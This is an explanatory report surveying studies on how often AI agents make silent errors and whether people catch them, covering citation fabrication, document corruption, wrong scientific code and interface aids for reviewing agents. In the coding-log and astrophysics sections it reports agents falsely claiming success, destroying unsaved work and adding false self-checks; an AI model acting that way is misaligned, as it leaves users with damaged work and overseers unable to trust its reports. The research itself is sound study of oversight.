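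To show how real data could fit their model, Huang and colleagues used records of one clinician reading 38 X-ray cases. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time but got 39.5% of cases fully right, compared with 44.7% alone. The difference is only two cases, so the example illustrates the trade-off without showing how common it is.

Lijo quantifies a similar trade-off in an earlier experiment, in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved an average of 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more errors per 100 answers. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives about 47 minutes, so using the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took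 less than that. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept this trade-off.

People with more expertise may be less willing to make this trade. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and examine the agent's work.

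### The errors that users never learn about

The main objection to this view is that users don't know the error rate. They estimate it from the errors they notice, which tend not to include silent ones.

In the first example, suppose the user eventually learns of only 2 of the 10 wrong results. She will estimate the error rate at 2% and conclude that a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.40 × 300 = 2.4 minutes. Since a check takes 5 minutes, she will correctly apply the rule and stop checking. But because the true error rate is 10%, she loses an average of 7 minutes per result by not checking.

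Once she stops checking, she also loses her best source of information about the error rate. Even checking everything might not correct her estimate. Her checks on 100 results would find about four errors. If she took 4% as the true rate, she would value each check at 4.8 minutes and conclude that it was not quite worth the time. To get the right answer, she would need to know that her checks miss 60% of errors.

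There is some reason to expect people to check too little. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that users overestimate what language models know and rely on AI more when its output takes a lot of effort to check.

Trusting an agent too much also loses more time than trusting it too little. With the figures in Lijo's example, a user who thinks that 2% of drafts are wrong when the true rate is 10% will check each one for about 4 minutes instead of 12. Five times as many errors get through, and the user loses about 12 minutes per draft, including the later damage. If the user guesses 1%, the loss is about 33.5 minutes per draft, but if they assume that every draft is wrong, it is only 7. A user who is unsure of the rate should therefore lean towards checking more.

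Lijo tested how a false error rate affected an AI reviewer, a version of Claude Sonnet, that checked drafts of financial briefs and could look up each figure in the original filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts.

When he told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When he said the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. At the stated prices, this saved about 21 minutes per brief and cost 135. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

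As Lijo says, this test provides no direct evidence about people. It does show how a false error rate can let errors through without affecting the reviewer's ability to recognise them. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that showed the figure was wrong, it corrected the figure.

Another part of the study supports light checking. Lijo had a cheaper model draft 20 briefs and planted no errors in them. The reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing. The two models together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the briefs alone. The cheaper model had made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so its work did not need a review at these prices. But Lijo knew it had made no errors only because he had compared all 140 briefs with the filings.

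A user could do something similar by checking a sample of results thoroughly. In the first example, the 5-minute check breaks even at an error rate of about 4.2%. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the user would need to do 71 thorough checks in a row without finding an error. Discovering a serious problem takes fewer checks. If 10% of results are wrong, 20 thorough checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one error.

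### Complaints in chat logs

For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Sonnet label 168,563 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The model classified 29,640 of them (18%) as failing to achieve what the user wanted. In 78% of these, the user gave no overt sign of trouble, such as a complaint or a correction.

If users knew only about the failures they complained about, they would know about 22% of them, close to the two in ten in the invented example. But the share of failures without an overt sign, 78%, is partly a result of short conversations. In almost two-thirds of the conversations in the sample, users sent only one message, so they could not complain in a later one. In conversations with several messages, the share fell to 54.7%.

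The difference between these figures can determine whether a user checks the agent's work. If the error rate is 10%, a user who noticed 22% of errors would expect the five-minute check to save about 2.6 minutes and would skip it. One who noticed 45% would expect it to save about 5.4 minutes and would keep checking.

Neither figure measures what users noticed, since people can spot an error without mentioning it. In one conversation, a user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT named Baltimore. The user asked for the number of murders there, then for the number in Chicago, which was higher. When the user asked again which city had the most, ChatGPT said Chicago. Potts and Sudhof count this as an invisible failure because the user never objected, but the questions look a lot like a successful check. They also count conversations that users abandoned, and some of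 those people probably left because they could see the answer was useless.

The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with GPT-4. Because they were with a chatbot, they don't measure how often people overlook a wrong change that an agent has made to a file. Many of the failures were also easy to see, such as answers that were too long or drifted off the subject. The labels seem fairly reliable, since Claude Opus confirmed 93% of a sample of about 1,000 failures, but even a different model cannot determine from the text what the user was thinking.

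The study shows that a company that counts complaints will miss most failures. Overt complaints were unusually common in conversations about software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because results there are easier to verify and users are often experts willing to argue with the AI.

### Damage in coding logs

The best evidence that the stakes are often low comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a separate study from the dark-patterns experiment. They analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects, combining SWE-chat with a larger collection of published logs. Using GPT-5.4, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work.

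In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by saying that an upload had succeeded when it had not. In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

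These figures suggest that a mistake will usually do little harm if the developer objects promptly. They are less useful for deciding whether to check, because Tang and colleagues could include only errors that a developer had caught and mentioned. Suppose that an agent mishandles refunds. If the developer objects in the next message, they lose a few minutes, and the log records the lost effort. If nobody notices for a month, customers may receive the wrong bills, and the session contains no complaint to count. Applying the cost rule requires an estimate of the loss from missed errors, but the logs mostly cover errors that developers caught.

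The low level of damage may depend on people watching. In 91.49% of the episodes where a log showed the ending, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The severity ratings are also rough. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's rating matched the one two experts had agreed on only 64% of the time.

The risks seem greater when people delegate more. Developers tend to give broader tasks to agents that run from a command line than to those built into a code editor. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 26.66% of command-line episodes and 20.36% of editor episodes. When an agent caused damage, the damage affected systems outside the project in 7.82% of command-line cases and 1.60% of editor cases. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the amount of delegation may not explain the whole difference.

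The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents misreport their work. Yang and colleagues' random sample, in which 37% of reports contained a false or unsupported claim, is better evidence because it did not depend on anyone objecting. To estimate the hidden error rate for other kinds of work, researchers would need to randomly sample that work too.

### Reactions to errors that people can see

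Even users who see every error may not adjust much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the ten were wrong, depending on the group. Participants could compare each diagram with the intended one and saw a summary of the results at the end.

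Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price for each task, and those who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. This gave participants a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Mean bid | Value of the chance if the tool failed at the same rate |
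|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but the mean bid fell by only 6 cents between the first and last groups, while the value in the right-hand column fell by 20. That column is only a rough guide, because participants had to write their own descriptions and may have doubted that they could do it well. Whether the errors were on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

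Anthis and colleagues measured people's willingness to use a tool, not their willingness to check its work. Their participants also had much better information than most users of agents, who aren't told how many results were wrong. If people respond this weakly to errors they have seen, discovering a few mistakes may not make them check more.

### The cost of checking can change

The rule treats the effort of checking and the user's skill as fixed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object to both assumptions. They argue that companies tell users to review an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing it well, and that long use of AI weakens the skills needed to review it. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators.

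Suppose a year of light checking reduced the user's chance of catching an error from 40% to 20%. Each check in the first example would then be worth 6 minutes instead of 12, so light checking would seem more sensible, partly because she had become worse at catching errors.

Making checks faster has the opposite effect. If a display that printed "37 of 40 rows written" cut the time a check takes from 5 minutes to 30 seconds, even a user who wrongly believed that only 2% of results were wrong would correctly decide to check. She would value the check at 2.4 minutes, which is too low but still more than the 30 seconds it takes.

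## Whether people catch fabricated sources and wrong edits

If people miss silent errors mainly because they are hard to check, they should catch most of the easy ones, but if they miss errors because nothing prompts them to look, they should miss easy ones too. Fabricated sources and wrong edits are a good test of this because some take much more effort to check than others. Looking up an invented article takes about a minute, while finding one altered amount in a reorganised ledger can mean reading the whole ledger.

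### Three ways a source can be wrong

| Problem | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A court case that no court ever decided | A search for the title or case name |
| Real reference that does not support the claim | A claim about a vaccine, linked to a study of eyes | Reading the relevant part of the source |
| Misquoted reference | A sentence in quotation marks that the source does not contain | A search for the exact words in the source |

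*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations that AI agents gave while working on unsolved biomedical questions. One agent reported that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to the eye study.

In Jeong's audit, only 0.7% of the citations pointed to a paper that does not exist. Of the rest, an AI judge found that 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, while a second AI judge, from a different model family, found 10.6%. A reader who checked only that each reference existed would therefore catch between 4% and 6% of the bad citations. Jeong has not yet compared the AI judges with medical experts, so the exact share of unsupported citations is uncertain.

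Some irrelevant citations are easy to spot. *BizSage* (2026), which introduces an agent for business research, checked the citations in twenty outputs from each of several systems. A rival agent, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five citations, but about 40% of its real ones were to sources in unrelated fields. A reader could probably recognise many of those by their titles.

It takes more work to spot a source that is on the right subject but does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with links. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them.

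Those last figures may exaggerate the problem. When a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers' software also applied it to the earlier sentences that had no link, including some that the agent may not have meant it to support. And when the AI judge was uncertain about a claim, it counted the claim as unsupported.

Models' citations became less accurate when they searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant stayed above 92%, so a reader who clicked a few links and glanced at the pages would not have noticed the decline.

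Some agents also invent links fairly often. In an example from *ReportBench* (2025), a model described a system for counting bus passengers and linked to a page that did not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten older models and agents. It counted a link as invented if the link did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy. The rate of invented links ranged from 3% to 13%.

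Together, the two agents that write long research reports invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with a simpler web search. However, nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from one Google agent, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, so research agents don't always invent more links than models with simpler search.

Misquotation is the least studied of the three problems. Rao and colleagues describe quotations that do not appear on the cited page, but they did not measure how common these are.

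### Whether readers open the citations

Those figures all measure how often agents make errors. Catching the errors depends first on looking at the citations, and several experiments suggest that readers usually do not.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some got relevant links, and others got links the researchers had picked at random from other people's questions. Hovering over a citation showed its web address.

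Participants checked a citation in only 193 (9.77%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Even random citations raised trust, though by less, which suggests that some people noticed the mismatch. Participants also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have made them suspicious, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

Ignoring the citations was reasonable because nothing depended on the answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave people more reason to look by asking 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Even so, the highest rates at which students hovered over or clicked on references were about 22% and 12%, both for ChatGPT. The study was small, and students may already have known the answers to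 questions such as why leaves change colour.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults search answers on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Some participants saw AI answers with reference links, and the researchers randomly varied whether those links were valid or were broken or invented. The links raised trust by about the same amount whether or not they were valid.

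Participants who saw the links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw AI answers without links, so the result was not simply due to everyone ignoring the links. But Li and Aral measured trust and did not ask anyone to find the bad references, so their experiment doesn't show how often people catch them.

The two trust experiments had conflicting results on whether bad citations are less convincing than good ones. A likely reason is that the random links in Ding and colleagues' experiment came from other questions, so readers could spot them from the address alone. An invented link on the right subject looks normal until someone opens it.

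### Invented references that passed professionals

Lawyers have much stronger reasons to check, because a court can fine them or strike out their filings. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 cases by October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented sources, and a filing often contains more than one kind.

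Some of these errors got into the decisions themselves. For *Payne v. State*, a Georgia case, the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as AI users and records two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. The state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order in May 2026. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on nonexistent authorities.

A document can go unchecked even when several people are responsible for it. A Delaware judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules over a brief in which the court had discovered invented authorities. One of them said he had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

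These cases show that people sometimes fail to check even when the stakes are high, but they don't show how often lawyers check. The database includes only errors that someone caught, and many came from people representing themselves. Nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers removed before filing, or how many the courts missed.

Courts have begun to require filers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new rule under which filers must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Checking that a source is cited accurately takes longer than checking that it exists.

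Invented references have also passed peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that the detection company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. They appeared in 53 of the 4,841 papers that GPTZero scanned, and each paper had three to five reviewers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that the number of invented references at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

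Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *GhostCite* and found that 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Among authors, 41.5% admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

People miss fabricated references partly because checking them all takes time. One reference is quick to look up, but Xu and colleagues point out that a paper may have 30 to 50. If two of a paper's 40 references are invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has only a 24% chance of picking at least one of the two.

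Confirming that a reference does not exist is also harder than finding one that does. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references that it could not match to a real work. A team of 16 people took about a month to check them and found only 739 to be invalid. Most of the others were presumably real works that were cited with errors or were missing from the databases.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often people catch invented references. The researchers searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and measured how much the share without a match had risen since before AI writing tools spread. From this increase, they estimated that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. The method does not identify which unmatched references AI invented. A study in *The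 Lancet* found only 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), so estimates of the scale depend heavily on the method and the papers covered.

Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

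This figure only roughly shows what reviewers and editors catch, because authors may have removed some of the references for other reasons and the sample leaves out rejected papers. Still, it suggests that most invented references in these papers survived a process in which several people could have looked them up.

### Damage that builds up over many edits

Readers checking for fabricated sources know where to look, because the citations are on the page. A wrong edit can be harder to find, because it may be in a part of the document that the user never asked the agent to change.

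Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage using pairs of instructions that should cancel out. In one pair, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If the model does both steps correctly, the result matches the original. The researchers chained ten of these round trips together, for a total of 20 edits:

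score after *k* edits = similarity between the original and the document after *k*/2 round trips

Each of the 52 kinds of document, including recipes, accounts and music notation, has its own similarity measure. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

The table shows the three best of the 19 models. A serious failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

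| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 10 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

Python code was an exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved only 11 of the 52 kinds of document this well. Programmers can already catch mistakes through failing tests, and the agents also seem to damage their files less.

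In the main experiment, the models rewrote documents directly. When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for editing files and running code, all four scored slightly lower. The agent setup was basic, and a better one might have helped. Newer models probably do less damage, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months to March 2026.

Serious failures in a few rounds accounted for about 80% of the damage, while other rounds left the document almost perfect. A user who carefully checked the first few edits would often find nothing badly wrong, and might stop checking before a serious failure happened.

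Weaker models mostly did damage by deleting content, while the best models mostly altered it. Counting the entries reveals a deletion but not an altered amount, so a better agent may make fewer errors, but the simplest check may catch a smaller share of them.

Laban and colleagues call the damage silent, but no person in their study looked for it. A reader might have noticed some of the larger failures immediately. The study reports how often the models made errors but has no data on how often people catch them.

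### What a comparison of versions can show

Software can compare two versions of a file and mark the lines that were removed or added. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to correct one phone number in a list of 500 customers. The comparison should mark only that customer. If it also marks another, she can see the unwanted change within seconds, without knowing where to look.

Now suppose the manager asks the agent to put the surname first in every record. All 500 lines change, so the comparison marks all of them, and a line with a wrong phone number is marked the same way as the rest. At five seconds a line, reading them all would take about 42 minutes, which is longer than the half-hour limit on watchfulness that Bainbridge described. She is likely to start skimming, because almost every line she reads is correct.

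Laban and colleagues found that models had the most trouble with edits that restructured a whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting into categories. These edits also produce the longest comparisons between the old and new versions, so comparing versions is least helpful for catching the damage they cause.

A more useful check would compare something the edit should have left unchanged. Moving the surnames should not affect the phone numbers, so the manager could extract those from both versions and compare them. For the charity's accounts, she could check that total spending was the same before and after the split. That would catch a changed amount, but not an expense in the wrong category.

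No one appears to have measured how many of these changes people find in documents and spreadsheets. The nearest evidence is the 39% catch rate (counting repairs) from the booking-system experiment, and people may do worse with a long document than with one short function.

### Astrophysics code that runs and gives wrong values

When an agent calculates something new, there is no earlier version to compare it with. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source research agent, on 18 astrophysics tasks. Fourteen required code for CAMB, a program that calculates properties of the radiation left from the early universe. The researchers had reference answers for these tasks and ran each one ten times with three systems, all based on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

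| System | What usually happened | Mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | About 91% of runs produced no valid output | About 0 |
| Agent without CAMB's documentation | About 47% of runs used suitable settings but calculated wrong values | 0.15 |
| Agent with the documentation | Most runs were right | 0.85 |

The agent without documentation scored higher than the model alone, but its errors were harder to notice. A scientist using the model alone would usually have known that something had failed, while one using the agent would often have received a curve with the right shape but the wrong height.

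Even with the documentation, the agent did badly on two tasks. In one, most runs left out a setting that affects the units. The code still ran, but the omission made the values wrong by a factor of about 100,000. A specialist might notice an error that large from the graph's scale, but a user who looked only at the curve's shape would not.

The other four tasks involved drawing conclusions from real data. In one, the agent had to estimate the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, from observations of exploding stars. Those data cannot determine the constant without an independent measure of distance. The agent had assumed that every value from 50 to 90 was equally likely, and its result only reflected that assumption. The middle of that range, 70, is close to the values astronomers have measured by other methods, so the result would look right.

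The prompt that Rawat and Flek print includes a request to estimate the Hubble constant, although they say the agent departed from its instructions by doing so. The agent failed by reporting its estimate as a measurement without warning that the data could not support one.

Rerunning the same analysis would give about 70 again, but changing the assumed range to 60–100 would expose this error by moving the result to about 80.

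On another task, repeating the analysis would have revealed the problem. Five attempts to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly 800. None came with a caveat, so a user who ran the analysis once would have had no sign that the estimate was unreliable.

An agent's own checks can add false reassurance. In *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (2026), an agent calculated that a black hole was shining at 560 times a standard theoretical limit, when the right answer was about half the limit. It added a note that it had confirmed the formula and the units. The researchers had deliberately made this agent too trusting, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

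Newer models can have a related problem. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra on scientific software and found failures in which an agent took its answer from a misleading screen. For example, a window can show the right label above the wrong data. An agent that checks its answer by rereading the same window will get the same answer, which in the paper's words "establishes consistency but not correctness".

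None of these astrophysics studies measured how many of the errors a human scientist would catch.

### Catch rates for the four kinds of error

Invented references are fairly good evidence that people often skip easy checks. One search can expose an invented case or article, yet lawyers, judges and reviewers have missed many of them. The effort of checking a whole list explains some of this, but it is a weaker explanation for a court filing with only a few citations.

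A prompt would probably help less with unsupported claims, reorganised documents and new calculations, because the user would still have to read the source or find a test that could expose the error. In the booking-system experiment, the warning that the tests were incomplete did not solve that problem.

To test directly why people miss these errors, researchers could give participants the same report, containing an invented reference, an unsupported claim and a wrong edit, and tell half of them that it contains errors. If the warning helped people find the invented reference but not the other two errors, that would suggest that they miss invented references because nothing prompts them to check, and miss the other errors because they are hard to detect even when people are looking.

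The times in the table are rough estimates. The catch rates come from different people doing different tasks, so they cannot show which kind of error is hardest to catch.

| Silent error | What exposes it | Cost of looking | Best measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success claim | The records, files or accounts that the agent says it changed or read | Seconds to count rows, but far longer to confirm that an agent read 240 files | Not measured: only the agents' error rate is known |
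| Fabricated source | A search for the title, a reading of the cited passage, or a search for the quoted words | About a minute for an invented reference, and several minutes for an unsupported claim | Invented references: about 15% gone between preprint and journal, in Zhao and colleagues' estimate, which is not a controlled test. Unsupported claims and misquotations: not measured |
| Wrong edit | A comparison with the original, or a test with a known answer | Seconds for a small edit, and most of an hour for a long one | Code: 39% found and repaired, in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Documents, spreadsheets and scientific calculations: not measured |
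| Unstated assumption | A list of the agent's choices | Seconds if the agent provides the list, and otherwise a search through the trace | Guessed aquarium price: noticed in 3 of 6 attempts, in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, with none corrected. Other assumptions: little evidence |

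## Whether better displays and warnings help users find errors

Several interface aids save users time, but there is much less evidence that they help people catch more errors. A better display should help if users miss silent errors because the interface hides the evidence. The aids researchers have tried are redesigned traces, live copies of the pages an agent visited, plans that users approve before the agent starts, prompts to think, and marks on doubtful passages.

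### A redesigned trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had earlier tried three displays. The checklist of requirements and assumptions did best, so they built it into Magentic-UI's trace and tested the new display on 12 new participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Each participant judged eight finished answers, four with a copy of the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, which makes this a fairer comparison than their earlier one.

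The new display kept the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the supporting text or screenshot and highlighted the relevant part. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. One participant liked seeing at a glance that the agent had chosen the most common breed of dog, an assumption they would otherwise have had to find by reading the trace.

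Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. They said whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
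| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

*g* = *J* × (new average − old average) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, pooled across the two groups, and *J*, slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. Confidence in accepted wrong answers rose by 1.18 points, *s* was about 1.35 and *J* was about 0.96, which gives an effect size of 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For overall accuracy, the researchers used a version of the measure suited to studies where each person tries both displays.

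The intervals are very wide, so a broad range of true effects is reasonably compatible with the data. For accuracy, the interval runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. The interval for time also includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

The small rise in accuracy did not come from catching more errors. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply the following counts:

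| Judgement | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The catch rate, counting detection only, was therefore 54% with both displays. With so few judgements, this result is compatible with a true change of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction, so it does not prove that the redesign was useless. To detect a ten-point rise reliably, researchers would need people to judge roughly 380 wrong answers with each display.

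Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have narrowed the difference. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

The change in confidence could matter more than the time saved. With the ordinary display, users who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than those who accepted a right one, so doubt was a useful reason to check again. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident. However, users accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display, and the people and tasks involved may have differed between the two sets.

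### Check marks copied from the agent's account

As in the earlier checklist, the green check marks were based on the agent's account, even where that account was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to users' false confidence.

Suppose the agent in the aquarium task guesses the youth price but writes in its trace that it found the price. The checklist then shows a green mark beside "find the youth price". The answer and the checklist come from the same false statement, though to the user they look like two sources that agree. The mark would look the same if the agent had found the price, so it should not make the user more confident.

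One participant said that with the check mark, the system seemed "100% confident". Another accepted an answer because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere in the process. The study did not include a version without the check marks, so it could not measure their effect on confidence.

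### Showing what the agent did not find or do

The yellow question marks had a better rationale, because they drew attention to gaps the agent had acknowledged. In the earlier comparison, one participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other displays suggested confidence in the result when "there really wasn't" any. Another pointed out that citations lead the user to retrace the agent's steps, which makes it hard to think of other sources.

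An agent's list of acknowledged gaps does not include sources it never considered. Every participant in the controlled study thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

Another approach is to show users what should have happened alongside what did. Liu and colleagues' ReUseIt system learns from earlier runs what a web page should look like before and after key steps, so the user can compare that with the current page. Nine users found that it made the agent easier to monitor and its failures easier to understand. Mittal and colleagues suggest interfaces that flag departures from the user's expectations, and "dry-runs" that preview a whole task before the agent does it, but they have not tested these ideas.

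In both the controlled study and ReUseIt, users got information about missing or unexpected results along with several other changes, so the studies cannot show whether that information alone helps people catch errors.

### Live copies of the pages

Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, brings users closer to the original evidence. It picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters in place. In one example, the agent had looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user could see the wrong location on the page, correct it there and get the right results without starting again.

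Fourteen people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and a display with ordinary links. Both displays included the full trace. Participants had to submit the right answer, so noticing an error counted only if they also corrected it.

Participants submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL (82%) and 42 of 56 without it (75%). When the agent's answer was wrong, they caught the error in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL (67.9%) and 17 of 28 without it (60.7%). Neither difference was statistically significant. The difference in speed was clearer. Participants who got the answer right took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it, and they reported less effort with it.

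HANSEL can also omit pages users need, as its software found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. But when an agent answers from memory without visiting a supporting page, HANSEL has no evidence page to show, and its absence could alert the user.

### Approving the plan first

Several agents show a plan before they start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve the outcome by editing such plans. The researchers divided 248 people into four groups. Two groups could edit the plan and two could not. One group of each kind also approved or corrected every action as the agent worked. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, to carry out six simulated tasks. Three of its plans were good and three were flawed.

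In one task, the agent had to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Its plan put both transactions in one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. The participants' tutorial had explained this limit. The agent failed every time when people could not edit the plan, and succeeded in only 10% to 13% of attempts when they could. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

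Editing could also make a good plan worse. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it. Across all six tasks, editing made no significant difference to success.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. For the flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of participants in each group gave an answer that matched the plan's quality. This measure is harsh because a flawed plan can still work. The plan for a credit-card payment counted as flawed, but the agent carried it out correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs, so people had some reason to trust it.

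Having users approve each action helped on one task, which involved a trip to Japan. The agent's plan was good, but it usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when users could see and correct its choices. More than three-quarters of attempts still failed, even though the mismatch was visible.

Editing an agent's plans lowered people's confidence in the plans, and approving its actions lowered their confidence in the execution. Both added to their workload. The lower confidence did not make people better at telling right outcomes from wrong ones.

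When users approve a plan, they cannot yet see choices that come up later, such as the guessed aquarium price. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested checks at selected points during the work. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. They shortened the time by about 29% when the error came early, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

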